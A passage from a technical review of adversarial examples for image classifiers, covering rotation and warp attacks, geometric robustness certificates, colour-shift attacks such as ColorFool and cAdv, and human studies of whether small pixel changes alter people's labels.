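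A network may misclassify an image at one angle, classify it correctly a few degrees further on, and then misclassify it again. For most images, only a few of the 775 combinations of rotation and translation cause an error, though for a sizeable minority, a fifth or more do. This makes testing harder. A defender who relied on gradient search would have reported 63% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network whose true figure was below 3%.

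### What training recovered

Engstrom and colleagues ran the same attacks on networks that had gone through L∞ adversarial training. Under grid search, the MNIST network was only 1.2% accurate, against 26.0% for an ordinary one. Shifts account for the gap, since the L∞-trained network scored 34.1% under shifts alone, against 89.8% for the ordinary one, while the two scored about the same under rotations alone. The L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network did a little better than an ordinary one, at 6.0% against 2.8%, but it classified fewer unaltered images correctly (80.2%). When they combined L∞ noise with a rotation and shift, the losses in accuracy roughly added up, which they took as a sign that the two kinds of robustness are largely independent.

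Training on the transformations themselves worked much better, at least for small images.

| Accuracy under grid search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| Random rotations and shifts in training | 95.8% | 58.9% | 32.9% |
| Worst-of-10 training | 97.3% | 69.2% | 52.8% |
| Worst-of-10 training and voting | 97.0% | 77.3% | 56.5% |

Worst-of-10 training is a crude form of adversarial training. For each training image, it draws ten random transformations and trains on the one with the highest loss, which makes training take about six times as long. A full grid search at every step would find worse cases but would require hundreds of times more computation. On ImageNet, worst-of-10 training added 21 points of robustness without reducing accuracy on unaltered images. Training with random rotations and shifts added less than two points of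 robustness and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by ten points.

Voting happens when the network is in use. The network labels several randomly transformed copies of the image, rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5% of the image size, and the most common label becomes the answer. Adding voting to a normally trained network can lower its accuracy. It lowered the MNIST network's accuracy under grid search from 26.0% to 18.8%, and the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered images from 92.6% to 80.4%. The best CIFAR-10 result, 81.5%, came from combining voting with worst-of-10 training over a wider range of transformations than the attacker could use.

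Some of the recovered robustness depended on the corners being black, a detail that would hardly matter to a person. In a smaller experiment, a CIFAR-10 network trained on rotations with black corners scored 59.9% under grid search when the attack also left black corners, but 40.6% when the attack filled them with a mirror image of the picture.

### How far apart the pixels are

Sharif and colleagues computed the pixel distances for two CIFAR-10 examples from Engstrom and colleagues. After the transformation, the network labelled a dog as a cat in one and a horse as a truck in the other.

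| Distance from the original | The two images | Largest possible | Every value moved by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (colour values) | at least 3,010 | 3,072 | 3,072 |
| L2 | at least 15.83 | 55.43 | 1.74 |
| L∞ | at least 0.87 | 1 | 0.03 |

The transformed animals are about nine times as far from their originals in L2 as the usual L∞ budget allows, and about 28 times as far in L∞. Raising the budget to include them would not work, because an L∞ budget of 0.87 is far more than an attacker needs to turn any image uniform grey. Sharif and colleagues chose only two pictures, but sharp edges make any shifted photograph behave a little like the black and white stripes, and a bright corner that turns black can by itself bring the L∞ distance close to 1. SSIM also tends to score shifted images as quite different.

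"The same" here can only mean the same label, because anyone comparing the images side by side can see a rotation of 30 degrees. Even without the original for comparison, black triangles in the corners show that a picture has been edited, although a tilt of a few degrees with the corners cropped off could pass for careless photography. Engstrom and colleagues limited the rotations and translations to keep the images visually similar, but they chose the limits by their own judgement and did not test them on people. That seems safe enough for labels, because people can still recognise a tilted horse.

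### Warps that people barely notice

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, came much closer to an invisible change by letting every pixel move separately. Their method, stAdv, gives each pixel $i$ of the new image a small arrow $(\Delta u^{(i)}, \Delta v^{(i)})$ that points to the place in the original from which the pixel takes its value. The arrows together form a flow field. An arrow usually ends between pixels, so the new value is a weighted average of the four pixels around its tip:

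$$x_{\text{adv}}^{(i)} = \sum_{q \in \mathcal{N}(u^{(i)}, v^{(i)})} x^{(q)} \left(1 - |u^{(i)} - u^{(q)}|\right)\left(1 - |v^{(i)} - v^{(q)}|\right)$$

Here $(u^{(i)}, v^{(i)})$ is the tip of the arrow, $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of its four neighbouring pixels, and nearer neighbours get more weight. Suppose a black pixel's arrow points a quarter of a pixel to the right, towards an adjacent white pixel. The new value is three quarters black and one quarter white, or 0.25. The pixel changes by 64 steps out of 255, eight times the usual L∞ budget, although the movement is much too small to see.

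The formula is differentiable, so an attacker can search for the flow $f$ by gradient methods. Xiao and colleagues minimised

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(x, f) + \tau \sum_{p} \sum_{q \in \mathcal{N}(p)} \sqrt{\left(\Delta u^{(p)} - \Delta u^{(q)}\right)^2 + \left(\Delta v^{(p)} - \Delta v^{(q)}\right)^2}$$

The first term is large while the network still scores some other class above the wrong one that the attacker wants. The sum is a smoothness penalty, in which $q$ now runs over the pixels next to $p$, and τ sets its weight. The penalty applies only when neighbouring pixels move differently, so sliding the whole picture sideways adds nothing to it, while tearing the picture adds a lot. As a result, the search produces gentle stretching. In the examples Xiao and colleagues plotted, the movement is concentrated on the main object and is strongest along its edges.

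Workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk judged how realistic the warped images looked. Each participant saw an original and its warped copy side by side for two seconds, then chose the more realistic one. The images were 299 by 299 pixels, the input size for ImageNet classifiers of the Inception family. Over 2,740 judgements by 93 people on 600 images, participants chose the warped copy 47.01% of the time, with a margin of 1.96 points. The 50% expected if the copies looked as real as the originals lies just outside that margin, so people had a very slight preference for the originals.

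Xiao and colleagues concluded that their images are almost indistinguishable from natural ones. Their test gives good evidence that the images are unsuspicious, since people who could compare them with the originals preferred the originals only slightly. It does not quite show that people can't tell the two apart, because someone can notice that a wheel has changed shape and still find both bicycles equally realistic.

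On MNIST and CIFAR-10, stAdv fooled undefended networks at least 98.8% of the time. Against networks trained adversarially with L∞ projected gradient descent, it succeeded on 28% to 50% of MNIST images and 32% to 49% of CIFAR-10 images. Carlini and Wagner's pixel attack, kept within the L∞ limit used in training, succeeded on at most 3% of MNIST images and 21% of CIFAR-10 images.

This comparison favours stAdv because the pixel attack's distortion was capped, while stAdv's was only penalised, so stAdv could distort images more when a network was hard to fool. The realism test does not show whether it did, because participants saw images made to fool an ordinary ImageNet network, and fooling a defended network may require larger warps. Researchers still adopted stAdv as a test for later defences, including those that use a learned perceptual distance to limit the size of changes.

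Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, set an explicit limit on the size of warps. Their elastic attack starts from a field of displacement vectors whose components are at most ε pixels, then blurs the field so that neighbouring pixels move together. With this limit, researchers can compare two defences against the same set of warps and train against that set. They used limits from 0.25 to 16 pixels on 224-by-224 photographs, and allowed the largest changes to be strong enough to confuse a person.

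### Robustness to noise and to movement conflict

If L∞ training doesn't protect against movement, a defender can train against both L∞ perturbations and movement. But Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that for one simple kind of data, no classifier can do well against both.

In their model the correct label $y$ is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature $x_0$, whose values centre on $y$, and $d$ weak features, whose values centre on $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is a small number that shrinks as $d$ grows. A single weak feature barely helps predict the label, but the sum of all $d$ predicts it well. An L∞ attacker with a budget of $2\eta$ can move the centre of every weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, so that the sum predicts the wrong class, while hardly changing $x_0$.

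Now arrange the features on a grid, like pixels. An attacker who can only rotate and shift gains nothing by moving weak features around, because they are interchangeable. But this attacker can hide the strong feature in any of $N$ positions. A classifier that looks for $x_0$ in its usual place resists the noise and fails when $x_0$ moves. If the classifier instead ignores all $N$ positions and adds up the remaining weak features, movement no longer matters but the noise defeats it. Tramèr and Boneh prove that for every classifier, the error rate averaged over the two attacks is at least

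$$\frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

As $N$ grows, this approaches the error rate of guessing. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give $N = 49$, but the formula alone guarantees little at that size because it doesn't specify the constant. Tramèr and Boneh stress that data of this kind are much simpler than real images and don't necessarily show that the conflict is inevitable in practice.

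They trained some networks against L∞ noise, some against rotations and shifts within Engstrom and colleagues' limits, and some against both. Training against both used whichever attack was stronger for each image. The L∞ budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 4/255, half the usual size, on CIFAR-10. The last column below gives union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every attack on the list.

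| Data | Trained against | L∞ noise | Rotation and shift | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L∞ noise | 91.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| MNIST | Rotation and shift | 0.0% | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | Both | 89.6% | 85.6% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ noise | 71.0% | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation and shift | 0.0% | 82.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 69.6% | 75.2% | 65.7% |

If robustness to the different attacks did not conflict, one network could match the best specialist on each, and union accuracy could reach 91.4% on MNIST and 71.0% on CIFAR-10. The combined networks scored about eight points lower on MNIST and five points lower on CIFAR-10. The conflict was therefore real but modest, far from the near-total conflict in the theorem. Training against only one kind of change did much worse, leaving union accuracy at or near zero.

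Part of the shortfall may come from the training method. Tramèr and Boneh point out that on CIFAR-10 a network could recognise a rotated image from its black pixels, apply a model specialised for rotations to it, and apply a model specialised for noise to everything else. This would achieve the best possible average over the two attacks, but adversarial training did not produce such a network.

Union accuracy also allows the attacker only one kind of change per image. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker mix them, for example by using half the rotation range and half the noise budget on the same image. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Mixing L∞ noise with L1 noise (a limit on the sum of all pixel changes) lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by only three points. Testing attacks separately therefore overstates robustness more when they include movements such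 as rotation, and photographs with both a slight tilt and some sensor noise are common.

Kang and colleagues found a worse trade-off with warps on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Training against elastic warps capped at 4 pixels or more generally improved accuracy against warps of that size but reduced it against every other kind of attack they tried, including attacks bounded in three Lp norms and changes to the numbers that JPEG compression stores. They chose the range of budgets for each attack so that the strengths were comparable, and the pattern held across the range. They were not confident, though, that their search found the worst warps, even with 100 steps.

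### Certificates for geometric changes

Grid search tests angles two degrees apart, so it can miss angles in between that fool a network. A robustness certificate has to cover every angle in the permitted range. The set of images permitted under an L∞ bound is easy to describe because each pixel value lies in an interval, but rotated images have no such simple description. As the angle changes, each pixel value follows its own irregular curve, and the rotated images together form a curve in the space of all images.

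DeepG, a method that Balunović and colleagues published in 2019, encloses the thread in a simpler shape. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) used it on behalf of the attacker, to prove that a whole range of transformed images still fools a network. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, explain its steps and present a faster version, Super-DeepG. For an image $x$ and a range of angles θ, the aim is to find two straight lines for each pixel that hold its value $g_x(\theta)$ between them:

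$$\underline{A}\,\theta + \underline{B} \;\leq\; g_x(\theta) \;\leq\; \overline{A}\,\theta + \overline{B}$$

DeepG begins by rotating the image to a number of sample angles. It fits the lower line as closely as possible beneath the sampled values, and the upper line above them. Between the samples a pixel's value may still cross a line, so DeepG next computes a number $L$ that limits how fast the gap $r(\theta)$ between value and line can change. On any interval from $a$ to $b$ this gives

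$$\min_{\theta \in [a,b]} r(\theta) \;\geq\; r\!\left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right) - L\,\frac{b-a}{2}$$

Suppose the value is 0.01 above the line at the middle of a one-degree interval, and this gap cannot change by more than 0.05 per degree. Within half a degree the gap can shrink by at most 0.025, so the value never falls more than 0.015 below the line. Lowering the line by 0.015 therefore makes it a valid lower bound for every angle in the interval. A verifier then carries the bounds through the network layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the network provably gives the right answer at every angle in the interval.

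The space between the lines also contains images that no rotation produces, since each pixel may take any value in its band regardless of the others. A proof can therefore fail even when the network classifies every rotated image correctly. Splitting the range of rotations into smaller pieces and certifying each one tightens the bounds. On the first 100 MNIST test images and rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, Cohen and colleagues certified 86% with pieces of six degrees and 98% with pieces of one degree, which was every image that the network classified correctly without rotation. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) instead uses a generative network to represent the transformed images, and reduced the average distance between upper and lower bounds on MNIST by about 40% compared with DeepG.

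DeepG's main drawback was that it was slow. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, it took about 40 minutes per CIFAR-10 image to certify rotations of up to 10 degrees, although they ran it on an older processor. Super-DeepG took under eight seconds for the same result because it replaces the step-by-step optimisation with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. It certified 65% of the first 100 images, and the network classified 74% of them correctly without rotation. The networks that Cohen and colleagues tested also passed certification for small changes of scale, for shears and, on MNIST, for shifts of up to one pixel.

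These ranges are narrower than those used by Engstrom and colleagues, whose attacks could rotate a CIFAR-10 image by 30 degrees and shift it by 3 pixels at the same time. Larger images are even harder to certify. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Super-DeepG certified 18 of 100 images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, on a network without special training for rotations.

A different type of certificate resembles the voting defence, with a proof attached. In randomized smoothing, the system transforms the input many times by random amounts and returns the label that wins the vote. If the vote is lopsided enough, a small further transformation cannot overturn it. For a shift, with random amounts drawn from a normal distribution of standard deviation σ, the vote is safe against any further shift shorter than

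$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the winning label and the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ at 2 pixels, a winner at 90% and a runner-up at 10%, the vote is safe up to about 2.6 pixels. The formula requires that two shifts in a row amount to one longer shift, which holds if pixels that leave one side of the frame re-enter on the other. Rotations do not combine so neatly, because each one interpolates and blurs the picture a little, and the proof has to allow for the difference.

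*TSS* (2020) presents transformation-specific smoothing, a general framework for certificates of this kind, and reports certifying considerably more than earlier methods. Such a guarantee applies to the vote, not to the underlying network. It also holds only with high probability, because the system estimates $p_A$ and $p_B$ from a finite number of samples. Cohen and colleagues, several of whom work at the aircraft maker Airbus, ruled out smoothing for that reason. They want to certify networks that find the runway during landing, but so far their method handles only classification.

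Geometric and Lp certificates both assume that the images they cover keep their original label. That assumption failed for MNIST at an L∞ budget of 0.4, but it is safe for a rotation of 10 degrees, where a person would hardly dispute the label. However, a geometric certificate covers only the transformation specified in it, including the interpolation formula, and a real camera that tilts does not interpolate between pixels. Dividing a range into pieces also depends on having very few parameters. A rotation has one and a shift has two, whereas a stAdv flow on a CIFAR-10 image has 2,048.

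## Colour shifts: recolouring an image without changing what it shows

Unlike a rotation, a colour shift leaves every pixel where it is and changes its value, often by a large amount. For example, a 32-by-32 picture in dull reds might have a typical pixel at 0.8 red, 0.4 green and 0.4 blue. Turning the reds into equally dull greens swaps the first two values. Each pixel changes by 0.4 in two of its three values, which gives an L∞ distance of 0.4 and an L2 distance of about 18. These are roughly thirteen and ten times the distances that the usual budget of 8/255 allows.

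A recoloured picture stays recognisable because pixels that had the same colour still match afterwards, which preserves outlines and flat surfaces. An Lp distance doesn't measure whether pixels still match. Raising the red value of every pixel by 0.1 makes a picture look slightly warmer. Raising it by 0.1 at a random half of the pixels and lowering it by 0.1 at the rest covers the picture with coloured grain. Every Lp distance is the same for both changes, as long as no value leaves the permitted range.

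Attackers who drop the Lp bound need some other limit on their changes, or they could replace the image with a different one. The main colour attacks differ mostly in which limit they use.

### Shifting every hue by the same amount

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, describe the simplest of these attacks, which later papers call SemAdv. It converts the image to HSV, a colour space with separate numbers for hue (the position on the colour wheel), saturation (how vivid the colour is) and value (the largest of the red, green and blue values). It then shifts hue and saturation by the same amounts at every pixel and keeps value fixed:

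$$x_H' = (x_H + \delta_H) \bmod 1, \qquad x_S' = \mathrm{clip}(x_S + \delta_S, 0, 1), \qquad x_V' = x_V$$

The attacker chooses only two numbers, a hue shift $\delta_H$ and a saturation shift $\delta_S$, by trying up to 1,000 random pairs until the network misclassifies the image. The hue shift can take any value. The saturation shift starts at zero and may grow only as attempts fail, because very grey or very vivid pictures look less natural. The first attempt, a random change of hue alone, fooled VGG16, an ordinary convolutional network, on more than 14% of CIFAR-10 images.

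Keeping value fixed is meant to protect the shapes, but shifting hues can still change how light or dark parts of a picture seem. For example, pure yellow and pure blue have the same value, although yellow looks far brighter.

### One bounded function for all colours

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, also treat all pixels of one colour alike, but they limit how far any colour may move. Their attack, ReColorAdv, looks for a single function $f$ and applies it to every pixel:

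$$(x_1, \ldots, x_n) \to (f(x_1), \ldots, f(x_n))$$

The attack defines $f$ on a grid of colours and interpolates between the grid points. The first constraint caps the change to each colour coordinate at ε. The second is a penalty, similar to the one in stAdv, that grows when neighbouring colours on the grid move in different directions, so an attack that lightens green should also lighten yellow-green.

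In ordinary red, green and blue values they set ε to 0.1, about 25 steps out of 255. They preferred CIELUV, a colour space with one axis for lightness and two for colour, in which distances roughly match how different two colours look. There they set ε to 0.06 on axes scaled from 0 to 1. They write that this allows 6 units of lightness but only 3 on each colour axis, because people notice colour changes more easily. By the scaling formula in the same paper, however, 0.06 amounts to 12 units of colour, so the attack as described is looser where they wanted it tighter. (Other attacks replace the norm with CIEDE2000, a standard formula for colour difference, as *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) mentions.)

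A single function still leaves the attack a lot of freedom. The CIELUV grid has 16 by 32 by 32 points, each with three coordinates, which gives 49,152 adjustable numbers for a CIFAR-10 image that has 3,072 values. Much of the restriction therefore has to come from the cap and the smoothness penalty. Laidlaw and Feizi found that, with a finer grid along the lightness axis, the attack might turn the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) describes a simpler related method, Adversarial Colour Enhancement, which adjusts colours with a piecewise-linear curve.

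Laidlaw and Feizi also prove that combining a recolouring with small pixel changes can produce images that neither can produce alone. Suppose a recolouring may darken or lighten a grey picture by up to 10%, and a pixel attack may change each value by up to 0.03. If two pixels both start at 0.8, the recolouring can darken them to 0.72, and the pixel attack can then raise the second to 0.75. The pixel attack alone couldn't lower the first pixel by 0.08, and the recolouring alone would give both pixels the same value.

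### Limits that depend on what the picture shows

People accept a wall in almost any colour but would stare at a person with green skin. Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, built their attack around this difference. A segmentation network first divides the picture into regions such as wall, sky or person. ColorFool then works in Lab, a colour space in which L is lightness, $a$ runs from green to red and $b$ from blue to yellow. It never changes L, and it adds one random shift of $a$ and $b$ to each region:

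| Region | Colours that a full-strength shift allows |
|---|---|
| Person | Only the original ones |
| Vegetation | From green to yellow |
| Sky and water | From green to blue |
| Everything else | Any |

ColorFool starts with small colour shifts and enlarges them after each failed attempt to fool the classifier. Its limits on these shifts work best for walls and curtains, because viewers hardly need colour to recognise them and have no reason to expect one colour over another. No range of shifts is safe for skin, so ColorFool does not recolour people. In a close portrait, the attacker can therefore change little besides the background.

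The limits on sky permit a vivid green, which lies within the allowed quadrant, but push an orange sunset towards blue. Red autumn leaves have the same problem as the sunset. The last row of the table is also very broad. It covers dogs and bananas as well as walls, and a purple dog is no more natural than a purple face. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) similarly criticises ColorFool for relying on a few sensitive categories chosen by hand and leaving the colours of everything else uncontrolled. Its own attack, NCF, recolours each kind of region using a library of the colours that such regions have in real photographs.

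*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) presents cAdv, an attack that uses a neural network to choose plausible colours. The network adds colour to black and white photographs. Its inputs are the picture's lightness, a few hints about the right colours and a mask that marks where the hints apply. The attacker keeps the lightness and adjusts the hints and mask until the classifier misclassifies the coloured picture.

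Adjusting the colourisation network's own weights also fooled the classifier, but the colours became unrealistic. Pictures that the attack pushed towards "golf cart" took on a green tint, like the grass around real golf carts, and the classifier labelled a car as a tench, a kind of fish, when the road beneath it turned blue. Classifiers seem to associate certain colours with certain classes, whatever the shapes in the picture.

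To keep cAdv realistic, Bhattad and colleagues group the image's colours into eight clusters and measure the colourisation network's confidence in its predictions for each. A road's colour is easier to predict than an umbrella's, because roads are nearly always grey and umbrellas can be almost any colour. The attack takes 50 hints from the original colours of the $k$ clusters with the highest confidence, which keeps those regions close to their true colours and leaves the ambiguous ones freer to change. With larger $k$, the images look more natural, but other networks misclassify them less often.

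This approach avoids ColorFool's hand-written list, but both methods mostly evaluate regions one at a time. A green wall and a pink floor may each be plausible even when the room as a whole looks wrong.

### How adversarially trained networks fared

Adversarial training against small pixel changes gave networks anything from no protection to a good deal of protection against colour shifts. The table shows results for ordinary networks and for networks trained against L∞ changes.

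| Attack | Network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| SemAdv | Adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| SemAdv | Adversarially trained ResNet-50, ImageNet | 100% | 85.8% |
| ReColorAdv | ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 3.0% |
| ReColorAdv | Adversarially trained ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 84.8% | 50.6% |
| cAdv | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 100% | 0.2% |
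| cAdv | Adversarially trained ResNet-50, ImageNet | 100% | 69.2% |
| ColorFool | ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.6% |
| ColorFool | Adversarially trained ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.1% |
| NCF | Adversarially trained ResNet-50, ImageNet | 100% | 7.8% |

The ImageNet experiments start at 100% because they used only images that the network classified correctly. The ColorFool rows count answers that stayed the same, right or wrong. The figures for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 come from Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing how real such images look. They chose images that the network classified with high confidence, which probably makes the attacks look weaker. This may partly explain why SemAdv did so little damage to the ResNet-50 and so much to the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues.

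Bhattad and colleagues made images to fool an ordinary ResNet-50, then tested them on a larger network, ResNet-152. With $k = 4$, the images fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-152 12.5% of the time and an ordinary one 14.1% of the time. Because this test did not attack the defended network directly, the later 30.8% success rate against a defended ResNet-50 is a better measure of what cAdv can do.

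The ReColorAdv results are the most surprising, because a network trained only on L∞ noise of 8/255 kept more accuracy (50.6%) than one trained on ReColorAdv itself (45.8%). TRADES, a variant of adversarial training also designed for pixel noise, kept 59.2%. When ReColorAdv changed colours in RGB with its limit of 25/255, the TRADES network's accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 81.3%. A recolouring can therefore far exceed the L∞ budget a network was trained on and still do little harm, which was not true of rotations and shifts.

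ReColorAdv limits how far each colour can move, whereas SemAdv and ColorFool can turn red into green. This probably explains much of the contrast between their results on the same dataset, though the comparison is rough because the networks and search methods also differed. The TRADES network lost most of its protection when Laidlaw and Feizi combined attacks. Adding noise of 8/255 to the CIELUV recolouring lowered the network's accuracy to 22.0%, and adding a stAdv warp as well lowered it to 5.7%.

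Training VGG16 on random colour shifts made it more robust to SemAdv. It kept 69.1% accuracy under attack, but lost about four points on unaltered images. Discarding colour did not protect networks against ReColorAdv. Laidlaw and Feizi trained networks that first convert every picture to greyscale, and the attack still reduced an undefended one to 4.1% accuracy, because $f$ can change lightness as well as colour.

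Filters that remove adversarial noise also work poorly against recolouring, because a recolouring contains little fine-grained noise. After JPEG compression, 42.6% of Bhattad and colleagues' cAdv images ($k = 4$) still fooled ResNet-50, compared with 12.7% of images from a standard L∞ attack.

### Whether people keep the label, and whether they notice

Fazlija and colleagues require an unrestricted adversarial example to be label-preserving and unsuspicious. They count an image as unsuspicious if people's average rating of how modified it looks is within a small tolerance of their rating for real images. A car recoloured from red to blue can easily meet both conditions, but a car under a green sky looks suspicious even though its label is preserved.

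None of the four original papers asked people to name the objects in recoloured pictures. Hosseini and Poovendran appeal to shape bias, the tendency to name new objects by their shape. They cite a 1988 study, but describe it in one place as comparing shape with size and texture, and in another as comparing shape with colour. The assumption that recolouring doesn't change what people call an object is still safe enough for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, since ships and trucks come in all colours. But ImageNet includes lemons, oranges and Granny Smith apples, and a hue shift could well change what people call those.

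Hosseini and Poovendran offered sample images as evidence that their pictures look unmodified. Laidlaw and Feizi offered samples and LPIPS, a distance between the internal activations that two images produce in a neural network. They found that adding ReColorAdv to pixel noise made the attack much stronger with little increase in LPIPS. LPIPS correlates with human judgements in general, but that doesn't establish that people would miss these particular changes. Laidlaw and Feizi later helped develop perceptual adversarial training, which uses LPIPS to limit how much an image can change, and tested it against ReColorAdv.

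Shamsabadi and colleagues used NIMA, a network that predicts how people would rate the quality of a photograph. On ImageNet, with ResNet-50 as the target, ColorFool's pictures scored 5.24 on average and the originals 5.23. But a version of ColorFool without colour limits for skin, sky, plants or water also scored 5.24, although Shamsabadi and colleagues call its colours unrealistic. So NIMA scores can't show that the limits make the pictures look more natural.

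Only Bhattad and colleagues had people judge the images. They repeated the realism test from the stAdv experiments but showed each pair of pictures for three seconds. A score near 50% again means that the altered picture looked as real as the unaltered one. For comparison, they included a standard L∞ noise attack at several sizes.

| Change | Average L∞ distance | Altered picture chosen |
|---|---|---|
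| Noise | 0.05 | 49.7% |
| Noise | 0.21 | 35.5% |
| Noise | 0.35 | 33.2% |
| cAdv, $k = 8$ | 0.43 | 47.6% |
| cAdv, $k = 4$ | 0.45 | 47.3% |
| cAdv, $k = 2$ | 0.49 | 43.7% |

People minded a colour change of 0.45 far less than noise half that size, which is strong evidence that L∞ distance ranks these changes wrongly. The result is weaker evidence that the recolourings look untouched. With noise of only 0.05, people chose the altered picture 75% of the time for mergansers, a kind of duck, and 27% of the time for photocopiers. That gap would be odd if each pair had shown two versions of the same photograph, so perhaps the pairs showed different subjects and people partly chose the picture they liked better.

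Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021) state in *Demiguise Attack* that people easily notice the changes made by SemAdv and ColorFool, though the paper promotes a rival attack. Fazlija and colleagues later found in human trials that people notice the recolourings of SemAdv, cAdv and NCF, at least when the attacks have to fool a defended network.

### Colour changes and newer models

Most of these results concern convolutional networks that only classify images. In *ColorBench*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. They shifted the hue of 493 pictures by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, either in the whole image, the object the question was about, or the largest unrelated region. The questions had nothing to do with colour, and human experts removed edits that looked unnatural or changed almost nothing.

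A model succeeded on a picture only if it answered correctly for the original and all nine recoloured versions. InternVL2.5-26B succeeded on 83.0% of pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 74.4%, and the much smaller LLaVA-OV-0.5B on 38.7%. Larger models generally did better, and reasoning in steps before answering also helped. The failures include pictures that a model already got wrong in their original colours, so the scores do not isolate the effect of recolouring.

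Liang and colleagues applied the same fixed shifts to every model, whereas SemAdv tries up to 1,000 combinations against one network and keeps the first that works. A model that passes Liang and colleagues' test may still fail against an attacker who searches. Images made to fool one network may also fail to fool another. *NatADiff* (2025) reports that NCF's images transfer relatively poorly between networks, including between convolutional networks and transformers, and suggests that this is because NCF may change only the colours of the source picture.

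## Small-norm changes that alter the label people give: experiments with human classifiers

A rotated or recoloured picture can keep its label even at a large Lp distance from the original. To find out whether a picture can also lose its label at a small distance, researchers have to ask people what the altered pictures show.

In three online studies, one each for L0, L2 and L∞, Sharif and colleagues tested whether small-norm changes alter the labels people give. The studies had 399 participants in the United States. Separate groups labelled different versions of the same images. If those who see only the original say "horse" and those who see only the altered copy say "dog", the two images are not perceptually the same. The researchers did not ask how similar two images looked, because people can call two pictures "similar" merely because both contain a lot of blue. Each participant labelled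 25 images, choosing from ten classes, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

Some participants saw unaltered test images. Others saw adversarial examples that fooled a network but were not designed to fool people. The rest saw misleading images, which were about as far from the originals as the adversarial examples but were designed to fool people as well as the network. Comparing the last two groups shows what besides distance affects the labels people give. The attacks targeted the two networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained adversarially, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10.

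To make the misleading digits in the L0 study, a member of the team edited 75 MNIST digits by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible and checking the network's classification along the way. The edits changed 4.48% of the pixels on average, or about 35 of 784. The adversarial digits came from an automatic attack that changed 4.90%.

For the L2 study, the researchers used structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern. They started from an image at distance 6 from the original, with a high SSIM for the adversarial version and a low SSIM for the misleading one. They then took gradient steps to fool the network, and after each step they rescaled the difference image δ to keep the distance at 6:

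$$\delta \leftarrow 6\,\frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

For L∞, the researchers ran projected gradient descent with the distance limited to 0.1. After each step, they raised the SSIM of the adversarial version or lowered the SSIM of the misleading one.

| Correct labels from people | Unaltered | Adversarial | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 4.5% of pixels, MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 = 6, CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
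| L∞ = 0.1, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

At the same L∞ distance, people labeled images correctly 79% of the time in one set and 36% in the other, so a defender can't tell from the distance alone whether an image has kept its label. In the L0 study, the participants' majority vote was right on none of the hand-edited digits. Even the adversarial images in the L∞ study lowered people's accuracy by 12 percentage points, a statistically significant drop, although the SSIM step was meant to make the changes less visible.

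The confidence ratings suggest that the hand-edited digits and the altered photographs misled people in different ways. Average confidence was 4.19 for the edited digits, not far below the 4.47 for unaltered ones, so people were fairly sure they were seeing a different digit. For the misleading photographs, average confidence fell to about 3, from 4.3 or more for the originals. Many of these photographs had probably become hard to recognise without coming to look like anything else. They still show that a small distance does not guarantee that people will give the same label. But they are weaker evidence that adversarial training teaches wrong labels, because a dog too smeared for people to recognise has no other correct label for the network to learn.

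### What the chosen thresholds leave open

Sharif and colleagues caution that their results do not mean that the adversarial examples in earlier papers were visible. The studies show which changes an Lp threshold permits, but an attack may never produce the worst of them. They also note that they tested only two networks and two datasets, and that at lower thresholds it might be impossible to mislead people, although some attacks on networks would then fail too. Labels are also only a proxy for similarity.

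Both datasets consist of thumbnails. Participants saw each image at its original size and enlarged two and four times, but enlarging a 32-by-32 photograph adds no detail. A small change can easily obscure a dog's muzzle that is only a few pixels wide.

The thresholds for the photographs were also high. To compare L2 distances with L∞ budgets, one can convert them into a root-mean-square change per pixel value, in steps out of 255:

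$$\text{average change} = 255 \times \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{d}}$$

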